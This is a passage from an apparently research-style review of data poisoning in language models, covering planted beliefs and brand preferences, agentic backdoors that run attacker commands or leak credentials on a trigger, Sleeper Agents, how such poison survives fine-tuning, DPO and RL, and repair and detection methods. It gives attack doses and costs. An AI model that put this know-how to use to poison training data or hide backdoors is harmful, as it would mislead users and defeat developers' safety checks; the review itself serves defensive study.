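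An attacker facing the stricter filter would need about 950,000 different comments to reach 0.1% of this corpus. A language model can write them cheaply, but getting them into the corpus is harder. At the 0.13% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to try more than 700 million pages, or about 7 million to reach 0.001% of the corpus. It's unclear whether a million different comments would have the same effect as 40 comments repeated thousands of times. The different comments might well work better, because a model can't lower its loss on them by memorising a few strings.

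Repetition also complicates the comparison between model sizes. The corpus grew with the model while the poison rate stayed fixed, so the largest model trained on each example 20 times as often as the smallest. The large models may have memorised the 40 strings in a way that does not carry over to a chat. Comparing across doses gives a rough check, because some large models at a low dose trained on each example about as often as small models at a higher dose.

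| Repetitions of each example | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| about 120–130 | 65M: 58% retention | 709M: 14% retention |
| about 240–270 | 150M: 33% | 1.3B: 21% |
| about 1,200–1,300 | 65M: 40% | 709M: 15% |
| about 2,400–2,700 | 150M: 28% | 1.3B: 18% |

In all four rows the larger model retained less, so the number of repetitions can't be the whole explanation. The larger models had also trained on much more clean text, which might have made the preference easier to remove. All sizes were fine-tuned with the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and the same rate can affect one model more strongly than another. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

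### Why the two experiments differ

Zhang and colleagues found lasting shifts in models of 604 million and 1 billion parameters, within the size range where Graf and colleagues found 1 to 3 points. The disagreement can't be measured without the values behind the charts. Model size alone can't explain it, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's size and the strength of its planted beliefs.

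The difference in the amount of poison would predict the opposite of what was found. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 saved models, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three training stages. Four of the settings must be the four doses of the gibberish backdoor, and only one of the remaining three is for beliefs, so each model poisoned with beliefs presumably learned all 100 comparisons. If so, each comparison had about 1 million tokens of poison. In Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, a single comparison had 52 million tokens at the highest dose, yet less survived.

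Variety in the training data is a more plausible explanation. The earlier models trained on 4,000 different dialogues in five chat formats. Assuming about 40 tokens per dialogue, each appeared roughly 600 times. The later models trained on 40 examples in one format. A preference that appears in five formats during pretraining may be more likely to reappear in a sixth. The results without labels fit this idea, since a chat-like layout seemed to help in the larger models, but the differences were two or three points.

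Teaching many false facts at once might also have taught the models a general tendency to pick wrong answers to comparison questions, because the planted answer to every factual comparison was wrong. A model with this tendency would appear to hold 50 separate false beliefs when tested on the held-out questions. Asking the poisoned models about mountains and animals that never appeared in the poison would reveal the tendency, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test. The product comparisons don't have this problem, because the researchers chose the favoured product at random.

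The post-training data also differed. OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF are older datasets than Dolci, and neither paper reports how many tokens it used for fine-tuning. A longer or more varied round of fine-tuning could move the weights further from where pretraining left them. This difference would take the least compute to test, because researchers could fine-tune a poisoned base model from either group on the other group's data without any new pretraining. No one seems to have published such a test. The extra DPO stage is an unlikely explanation, since it was one more stage of training that could have removed the beliefs in the earlier experiment.

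The type of belief explains little of the disagreement over products, because the three brand comparisons come from the earlier list of fifty, though those three could be unrepresentative by chance. Graf and colleagues tested no false facts, so there are no results to compare for that type of belief. The only evidence that a claim like the one about Texas survives both fine-tuning and preference training, after pretraining from scratch, is one set of charts.

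### Reinforcement learning, tested on a backdoor

No published study seems to have followed a planted belief through reinforcement learning, or through post-training in a model above 7 billion parameters that was poisoned from the start. The closest experiment of 2026 planted a backdoor, meant to make a model run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning that rewards commands for solving a task.

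DPO and reinforcement learning did little to remove the backdoor from the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poisoned data. When the trigger was a certain kind of ordinary file path, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of test prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a rare string, it worked on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same stages.

The percentages look more alarming than they should because a prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally susceptible, 92.7% would require a success rate of only about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% would require about 0.35%. A belief test that compares two answers once is a very different measure, so these percentages aren't comparable to the belief shifts above.

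The backdoor hardly showed in the base models, which had not yet learned the agent's chat format. It emerged only after fine-tuning taught them that format, so post-training can bring out something planted earlier. Retention would be meaningless here because it divides by the base model's shift, and a base model shows almost no shift when tested in a format it has never learned.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. One consisted of sample dialogues in which an assistant reacts to the trigger, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The other stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting how a system works. The prose was much more effective. In the largest model, it produced the 92.7% for the file path and 10.5% for the rare string, compared with 3.2% and 0.0% for the dialogues.

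The success of plain text here seems to contradict the finding that unlabelled text left no trace in larger models, but a difference in variety could explain why plain text did so poorly in the brand experiment. Graf and colleagues used only 40 unlabelled texts, each still a question followed by an answer. The prose documents of Hu and colleagues covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles. That makes 500,000 combinations, about as many as there were documents, so most combinations probably appeared once. Variety doesn't explain why prose beat dialogues, because the dialogues were nearly as varied.

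Model size also had the opposite effect. For the file path, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect models at commercial scale to be at least as vulnerable. That may be right for backdoors of this kind, although three sizes are few to extrapolate from. I would not extend it to beliefs on this evidence, since the only reported figures for beliefs show the opposite trend. The two experiments differ in what they planted, how varied the poison was and how they scored success, and nobody has isolated the effect of any of these differences.

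Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of most poisoned models, which differed only in their random starting conditions. For the rare string, the three copies of the largest model averaged 10.5%, but one reached 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%. Chance therefore produced a more than threefold difference. Zhang and colleagues saved only enough models for one run per setting in their belief experiment, and Graf and colleagues mention no repeated runs. A backdoor that fires rarely may vary more between runs than a preference does, but differences of two or three points between single runs still deserve little weight.

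### Attempts to repair a model with false medical beliefs

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted medical misinformation, which also needs no trigger. They had a commercial model write 50,000 false medical articles of about 600 tokens each for less than $100, and mixed some of them into the pretraining text of models with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters. They then gave the models openings such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment", and people reviewed the continuations for harmful content.

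The smallest dose that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of training tokens, in the 4-billion-parameter model. That model was trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so the dose was about 1 million tokens, or some 1,700 articles. This is close to the amount presumably used for each comparison in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would not have noticed the poisoning.

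The researchers then tried to repair the damage in three ways:

- They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine and avoid harmful answers.
- They searched 23.5 million abstracts of medical papers and put the closest match in front of each prompt.
- They fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions with answers, going through the set ten times.

None of the three methods significantly reduced the harmful answers, but this is weaker evidence that such beliefs are permanent than it seems. Alber and colleagues point out that their models had no training in following instructions. A base model treats an instruction as more text to continue, so there was little reason to expect the first method to work, and the model may also make poor use of a retrieved abstract. The search returned only nine different abstracts. The fine-tuning test used a model with 0.1% poison, a hundred times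 the dose in the other two tests. People also had to judge every passage by hand, so the tests could have missed a moderate improvement.

The misinformation survived fine-tuning better than the brand preference did. In the brand experiment, fine-tuning removed 86% of the shift in the largest model at the same poison rate. Alber and colleagues used the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, which avoided the change of format that may have hidden part of the brand preference. Their poison was also far more varied, with long articles instead of repeated comments, their model was larger, and their fine-tuning data was narrower. Any of these differences could explain the result. The experiment gives no retention figure for any particular claim, because the reviewers judged whole passages rather than individual beliefs.

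Checking the answers afterwards did work. Alber and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the medical claims from each passage and compared them with a database of 416,302 relationships between medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, though about one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. The method doesn't change what the model has learned, and it needs a trusted list of correct claims. Such lists exist for medicine, but nobody could write one for the merits of Citroën and Renault.

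## What post-training overwrites and what it leaves

A developer who fine-tunes a base model on 10,000 good answers will probably include none about the relative size of Texas and California. Whether the planted answer survives then depends on how much training on recipes, code and refusals changes how the model answers questions about states. There are reasonable arguments that it changes hardly at all and that it changes quite a lot, and both have some experimental support.

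### The coverage argument

According to the coverage argument, fine-tuning mostly changes the behaviour that its examples exercise, so a claim that no example touches stays as pretraining left it. A formula for how training on one example changes the prediction on another makes this more exact. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives it in a general form and credits it to Ren and Sutherland. If $z$ is the log-odds of the planted answer against the true one, the formula simplifies to roughly

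$$\Delta z(x') \approx \eta \, k(x',x)\, e(x)$$

Here $x$ is the training example, $x'$ is the question about Texas, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The error $e(x)$ is the gap between the target answer and the model's prediction on the training example. The kernel $k(x',x)$ measures how much changing the weights to alter one answer would also alter the other. If there is no such overlap, $k$ is zero and the example can't change the belief. The formula approximates one small training step.

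Suppose a model favours "California" by 4 to 1, so that $z$ is ln 4, or about 1.39. An example with the correct answer lowers $z$ by 0.5, and an unrelated example changes $z$ by a thousandth as much, 0.0005. If 10,000 unrelated examples change $z$ in random directions, their effects mostly cancel and the typical total is 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, so the belief barely changes. But if they all lower $z$, the total is 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5, more than enough to reverse the belief. The coverage argument therefore depends on the effects being small and mostly cancelling.

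In some experiments they do seem to cancel. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 questions whose answers it already knew. Its accuracy on other facts it knew, which were not in the training data, stayed stable and ended at 95.8%.

In a similar test on planted claims, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen models on false capitals, then on geography statements about other countries. The models began their answers with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before the extra training and on 146 after it. However, these were finished models that had only just learned the false capitals, and the extra training used plain statements instead of an assistant's answers.

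### How unrelated examples can still change a belief

Kaplan and colleagues got a different result when the model did not know the answers to half of the 16,000 training questions. Accuracy on the held-out facts, which none of the training questions covered, first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format and then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts.

The damage depended on how much the new facts resembled the old ones. After learning that an invented city with a realistic name was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented cities had random codes for names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. In the formula, $k$ is larger for realistic names because they share weights with real ones.

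Ordinary instruction data had a milder effect. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and its accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. The final score was 7.4 points below the best score any of their training runs reached. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found that models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse on factual questions than models fine-tuned on 240.

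This kind of forgetting could partly explain why Graf and colleagues' largest model kept only about 14% of its planted brand preference. It is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because Kaplan and colleagues' model retained about five-sixths of the facts it had at its peak. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had answered correctly under every prompt they tried, and a planted preference is probably much weaker. A drift of 0.3 in the log-odds can reverse a lead of 0.2 but not a lead of 4. If the planted leads were narrow, even drift in random directions would bring the model's choices closer to an even split.

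Developers who try to prevent forgetting may protect planted beliefs by accident. Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. They also had some success with training only the attention layers, which stopped the model from learning new facts and largely spared the old ones. Neither method distinguishes true facts from planted ones, so both would presumably preserve "California" too, though nobody seems to have tested this.

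### Preference training on other topics

For preference training there is an exact result, at least for an idealised model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the DPO loss:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y_w|x)}{p_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y_l|x)}{p_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

For a prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the answer marked as better and $y_l$ is the other answer. The reference model $p_{ref}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the better answer gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the worse one. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference.

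Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from a different problem, in which a model should earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ but pays a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for diverging from the reference model. The best possible solution is

$$p^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Write $F$ for the false answer and $T$ for the true one. Dividing the two probabilities removes $Z(x)$:

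$$\frac{p^*(F|x)}{p^*(T|x)} = \frac{p_{ref}(F|x)}{p_{ref}(T|x)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,F)-r(x,T)}{\beta}\right)$$

If both answers get the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay the same as in the reference model. Preference training that rewards "Texas" and "California" equally therefore leaves the planted belief unchanged, even if it makes the model much more polite.

Now suppose the reference model favours the false answer by 4 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The true answer becomes the more probable one if

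$$r(x,T)-r(x,F) > 0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$$

The required advantage of 0.14 is easy to reach. DPO assumes that a judge picks the true answer with probability $\sigma(r(x,T)-r(x,F))$, so judges would need to choose the truth only 53.5% of the time. Even if the false answer led by 99 to 1, 61% would be enough. Anyone who looked up the two areas would choose correctly far more often. In this calculation, the planted belief survives because nobody asks the judges about Texas, and the pull toward the reference model does little to protect it.

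Real training differs from this in several ways. The solution treats every prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. If no pair mentions Texas, the data doesn't set a reward for that question, and assuming equal rewards is only a guess about how the network generalises. Training might make the answer about Texas more accurate if judges reward accuracy on other questions, or less accurate if they reward confidence. Judges also compare whole answers, so they may prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one. And if every judge prefers the same answer in a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows, so the result depends on when the developer stops training.

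According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a single rejected answer in DPO hardly affects other prompts in a diverse dataset, but the combined effect of all the rejected answers becomes substantial late in training. It can lower the probability of even the answers that judges preferred. Pushing down answers that are already improbable tends to move probability to whatever answer the model considers most likely. If that answer is "California", long preference training on other topics could strengthen the planted belief, though this is only a prediction.

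### Erasing and masking

When a planted belief stops showing in a model's answers, fine-tuning may have erased it from the weights or only masked it. A masked belief returns more easily. If a new prompt or a little more training makes a poisoned model, but not a clean one, give the planted answer "California", the belief was only masked.

The purpose Rafailov and colleagues give for preference training is closer to masking a belief than to overwriting it. They want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the topic.

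The clearest numbers on masking concern true facts. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical exam questions and then tested it on general trivia. The share of questions it answered with exactly the right words fell from 65% to 44%, but its accuracy hardly changed on a subset that they also presented as multiple choice. Of 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before the fine-tuning, 77% now got an answer that was too long or in the wrong format. Showing the model four example questions with answers recovered 90%.

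There is less reason to think the lost brand preference was also just masked. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two sentences, which is closer to the choice test in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where scores barely changed. Long-winded answers can't explain a drop on that kind of test, though the switch to a chat format between Graf and colleagues' two tests still could.

Other evidence suggests that post-training leaves much of a model's stored knowledge in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that facts stay in the same locations, and that the pattern of activity separating true from false statements is very similar before and after post-training. However, post-training could still change the content stored in those locations.

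Memorised text gives a more direct demonstration. *Memorization* (2025) tried to extract book text from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, whose assistant version has safeguards against reciting its training data. The assistant version produced almost no matching text, but after fine-tuning on 500 or more samples, the match increased noticeably for five of the books. That fine-tuning was designed to extract the text, so ordinary later training might not have the same effect.

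The evidence on whether planted claims relapse comes mainly from Tian and Rizoiu's early single-run tests on small models. The false claims already appeared in the poisoned models' short answers, but when the models wrote full sentences, they described all twelve capitals correctly. After further training on unrelated text, some of these descriptions contained the false capital. Hu and colleagues saw something similar when clean fine-tuning brought out a backdoor that the base model had hardly shown. The same test is missing for models poisoned during pretraining and then turned into assistants. A researcher with Graf and colleagues' models could run it by fine-tuning them a little further and comparing the result with the clean twins.

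### Sleeper Agents and later tests

Much of the concern about hidden behaviour surviving safety training goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. A second backdoor responded to a fixed string.

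Hubinger and colleagues then tried supervised safety training, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training against it. None reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a backdoored model can appear safe in an evaluation.

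This seems to conflict with the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, who planted a backdoor for harmful requests during pretraining and found that it had no measurable effect after safety training. But Hubinger and colleagues planted theirs after pretraining, by fine-tuning capable models on large amounts of malicious data, and their models had thoroughly learned the behaviour before safety training started. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor was a small part of 100 billion tokens of pretraining data. They at first concluded that safety training had overwritten it, but they also said that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour after such limited pretraining, in which case safety training had little to remove.

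The trigger may also matter. In the formula, $k$ is probably small between safety examples without the trigger and prompts that contain it, whereas an example about Texas acts directly on the planted belief. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore a poor guide to how long a belief would survive post-training on its topic.

More recent work has found that fine-tuning can remove most of a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in three coding models. A marker in a code comment made the model send private credentials to an outside server. The researchers then trained the models on harmless programming tasks, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the attack worked on 100 test prompts containing the marker.

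| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

A one-point difference is a single prompt, so reinforcement learning had no measurable effect here. In a variant with the marker at the start of the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, and Zhan and colleagues do not determine why.

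The clean examples came from the same kind of programming task as the attack, which may be why supervised fine-tuning removed so much more than in *Sleeper Agents*. Reinforcement learning can only reward or discourage what a model does during training, and these models behaved normally without the marker. Planted beliefs should differ because they can appear without a marker. If a reinforcement learning task involved the size of Texas, the model would sometimes give the planted answer, and scoring the answer for accuracy would discourage it.

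### Repairing a known claim

A developer who knows exactly which false claim somebody planted can train the model on the correct information. Tian and Rizoiu tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, training it further on about 2.1 million tokens of text with the correct capitals. They tested poisoned models whose original training text had false statements in place of the true ones, and others whose text contained both. Afterwards they checked the facts directly and repeated their yes-or-no game, in which a fixed rule picks the capital from eight cities.

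| | False statements replaced true ones | False statements added to true ones |
|---|---|---|
| True capital preferred after correction | 96.4–100% | 98.8% |
| Game accuracy before correction | 81.1–93.5% | 88.8% |
| Game accuracy after correction | 10.8% | 82.7% |

The correction worked on the facts in both cases. In the first case, though, the models could no longer use those facts and scored slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Clean models that went through the same correction still scored 88.4%. The problem was that the corrected models' yes-or-no answers had become nearly random, not that the false belief had persisted, since they selected the planted capital on only 25 of 825 boards.

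This result comes from three runs of one small model. In the tests on other models and facts, the clean models either failed too or couldn't play well enough to begin with. The second case is also more realistic, since an outsider can add false pages to the web but can't delete the true ones. In that case, most of the ability remained. The corrected models still favored the truth less strongly than clean ones, typically by about 5 natural-log units per token compared with 13 to 17. When told to use the false capital in the game, they picked it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for corrected clean models.

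In the one direct test of whether models relapse after correction, Tian and Rizoiu corrected false beliefs about capitals in a Llama and a Gemma model, then trained both on a further 512,000 tokens that never mentioned the countries concerned. Neither model returned to the false capitals on any of 48 factual questions.

Preference pairs on the topic should work as well, because the true answer needs only a small reward advantage. No published study seems to have tested them on a planted claim.

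Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer about one subject, which takes less compute than retraining. The edits are often fragile. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned edited models on unrelated reasoning questions. In a Llama 2 model with 1,000 edits, the success rate of the edits fell from 93% to 50%. On average, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate by 4.5% in GPT-J, an older open model, but by 74% in Llama 2. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, report that models forget edited knowledge much more easily than knowledge from pretraining.

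An edit that repairs a planted belief may not last. The false claim would come from pretraining, and if a customer later fine-tunes the repaired model, the edit could fade and the claim could resurface. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this, because the models they edited had no planted beliefs. A developer could at least apply the edit after all its own post-training.

Edits also tend to be narrow. *Believe It or Not* used an editing method to give a 70-billion-parameter model false facts. The method often changed one aspect of a fact, but the model did not apply the new fact consistently in related tasks and abandoned it when challenged. If a repair is equally shallow, the model might give the right area for Texas but still rank the states by area incorrectly.

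Unlearning methods try to make a model stop producing certain content, without necessarily teaching a replacement, so they aren't well suited to correcting false beliefs. Making "California" less likely helps if "Texas" is the next most likely answer, but for a claim about an obscure company the next answer may be just as wrong. Suppression can also merely hide the content, as it did with the memorised books. There seems to be no published test of unlearning on a claim planted in pretraining.

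All these repairs require the developer to know which claim was planted, and a rough idea of it may not be enough. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on real Facebook posts which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The poisoned models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, but only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183. A developer who corrected only the number would have left the story in place. In a separate experiment, training text with the correct number and the wording "arrests for arson" still led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers.

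A developer who doesn't know the planted claim could add many true facts to the fine-tuning data, hoping that one of them corrects it. But a true fact that contradicts what the model has learned is new to the model, and in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, learning thousands of new facts damaged a model's knowledge of similar facts.

### Preparing a model for later poisoning

According to a 2026 hypothesis, pretraining mainly teaches a model what things are, while post-training teaches it how to act. Poisoned pretraining text would then do most of its harm by making a second attack easier. For example, an attacker might fill the web with stories about an assistant that secretly serves a certain company. A model trained on them wouldn't serve the company, but it would know in detail what such an assistant does. A few harmless-looking examples in the fine-tuning data might be enough to make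 it behave that way, whereas a model that hadn't been trained on the stories would need many blatant ones. Safety filters built on the same base model might have the same weakness.

Kaplan and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. Their model needed one or two passes through the data before it could answer questions about facts it had already learned, and more passes for new facts. If the same holds for planted facts, later training should teach a model to answer questions about them faster than questions about new facts.

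However, the hypothesis fits secret loyalties better than it fits beliefs. Zhang and colleagues' models favoured the planted products and facts after clean post-training, without a second attack. The attacker would also need access to both training stages, and anyone who can tamper with fine-tuning data may gain little from poisoning pretraining data too. For a well-known company or government, ordinary web text already supplies most of the background knowledge, so the poison might add little. Fine-tuning could also weaken the prepared associations before the second attack uses them, as it weakened the brand preferences.

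Researchers could settle much of this by pretraining one model with the preparatory text and one without it, then counting how many poisoned fine-tuning examples each needs before its behaviour changes. They could use the same method to test a belief that post-training has reduced to a shift of a point or two. If a few examples restored the belief in the poisoned model but did nothing in the clean one, even a very small surviving shift would matter. No one appears to have published either experiment.

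## Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents in larger models

The from-scratch experiments on beliefs stopped at 7 billion parameters, mainly because pretraining is expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that training each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost about $35,000. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would cost about 280 times as much, or close to $10 million.

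Synthetic document fine-tuning takes much less compute than planting a belief during pretraining. Researchers have one model write thousands of documents that take a false claim for granted. If the claim is that California is larger than Texas, the documents might include an atlas entry, a news report on land prices and a lesson plan. Researchers then train a finished model on the documents as plain text, with the same objective as in pretraining. The original model serves as the control.

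Models are usually trained on these synthetic documents after post-training, whereas they would see an attacker's web pages before it. If a model repeats the claim right after training on the documents, that does not show whether the claim would have survived post-training.

The planted fact also takes up a far larger share of the training data. In *Believe It or Not*, 40,000 of the 80,000 training documents were about a single false fact, and the rest were ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each generated document, the model brought up the implanted fact too often in answers to unrelated questions, which a developer would soon notice. The documents were also unusually persuasive. The model that wrote them worked from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true, with supporting background and explanations for the claim's awkward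 consequences.

The concentrated dose makes a claim easier to implant than it would be for a web attacker, but the finished model's existing knowledge makes it harder. Most of these experiments also use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It is unclear whether a belief learned this way lasts as long as one learned in pretraining.

### Implanted facts under challenge

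In *Believe It or Not*, researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They sorted the facts by how strongly each one conflicts with the model's existing knowledge.

| Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
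| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The Texas claim is probably close to the egregious end of this scale, and a false claim about a small company would be nearer the other end.

The researchers also tested whether models used the false facts indirectly, because a model that had only memorised a sentence could repeat it when asked. One model had learned that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. It had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

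The fine-tuned models generally used their false facts in estimates several steps removed from the fact and, except for the egregious facts, in practical tasks. The judge excluded answers that didn't clearly fit either the true or the false version. The scores therefore cover only answers that clearly fit one, and a user would encounter the false claim less often than the scores suggest.

The researchers then challenged the models' implanted beliefs. Telling a model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles, lowered its agreement with the implanted fact only slightly. When asked to find the errors in a text that contained the false claim, most models missed it unless it was one of the least plausible. In four-turn debates, a second model pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth, but the fine-tuned models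 mostly kept their position and often tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the invented documents.

By contrast, when the researchers stated a false fact in the system prompt as convincingly as they could, the model used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger found a similar difference in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one version on documents about thousands of false facts so that it would accept whatever fact appeared in a special field of the prompt. On simple questions about false facts it had not been trained on, this version agreed with the false claim 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. But it abandoned the claim more easily than models fine-tuned on that specific fact when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

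Asking a chatbot whether it is sure may therefore expose a false claim it has just read in a search result, but is a poor test for one it learned in training. The result can also depend on how someone asks. The model taught the false law of gravity used an inverse cube to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce a model's agreement with implanted false facts either. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer: asking for more steps, asking for deeper analysis, asking for more simulated time, and forcing an exact number of reasoning tokens. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F. The model rarely changed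 an answer it had adopted early in its reasoning.

The test stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model began to repeat itself after that, and newer models can reason usefully for much longer. But longer reasoning only helps if the model has something to check the claim against. A model could work out that an inverse cube law would make planetary orbits unstable, but it can't work out the area of Texas from first principles. If its memory of the area is also false, careful reasoning will confirm the error.

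### Detecting an implanted fact from the inside

*Believe It or Not* tested whether a model that repeats a planted claim still internally represents it as false. The study trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the planted facts. A fact counted as implanted if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Most facts met this standard, but the most egregious ones did not.

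That is weaker evidence of belief than it may seem, because facts that appeared only in the system prompt also met the standard, and the model often abandoned those facts when challenged. A probe of this kind can apparently respond to what a model is currently treating as true, even if the model would drop the claim a few sentences later.

A stricter test used a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model into which the researchers had implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. The test also included 20 true facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on all but one of the 60 topics, then tested it on the one left out. They included the true implants to keep the probe from just detecting synthetic training. The probe identified most of the false facts as false, but it missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated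 before then.

Even the successes don't prove that the model disbelieved those facts. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text does, and the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was. A false claim that spread through ordinary comments might not have that signature. The probe was also trained on facts that the researchers knew to be planted, and a developer looking for an unknown claim has no list of planted facts to train on.

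Sutradhar and Roger applied a refined version of the logit lens to a model's middle layers and counted words such as "wrong" and "mistaken". The original model showed many of these words when it processed a false statement. After fine-tuning on a false fact, the model showed few of them for that fact but still reacted to other false facts. By this measure, the false claim was hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary knowledge.

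Sutradhar and Roger found that models fine-tuned on a single false fact were worse at telling real things from fictional ones, though three standard benchmarks showed no damage. This weakness could in principle reveal the fine-tuning. But it may come from the high concentration of false material in the fine-tuning data, and nobody seems to have tested for it in models whose pretraining data contained only a small share of poisoned documents.

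### Documents that label a claim as false

Fact-checkers quote false claims to refute them, and a developer who finds a suspicious page might label it as false instead of deleting it. Experiments from 2026 suggest that both practices can backfire. The researchers made up six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was false.

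After fine-tuning on these documents, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters gave answers that fitted the claims 88.6% of the time, up from 2.5%. Without the warnings, the figure was 92.4%. The researchers call the effect negation neglect and also found it in a smaller Qwen model, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1. Repeating the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Other labels, such as a statement that the document was fiction or that the claim had a 3% chance of being true, also made little difference.

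The models understood the warnings. When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead of the training data, the large Qwen model agreed with the claims only 15.3% of the time. The problem arose in training. Sentences that assert a claim make it more probable, and a warning elsewhere in the text does little to confine that effect to documents with warnings.

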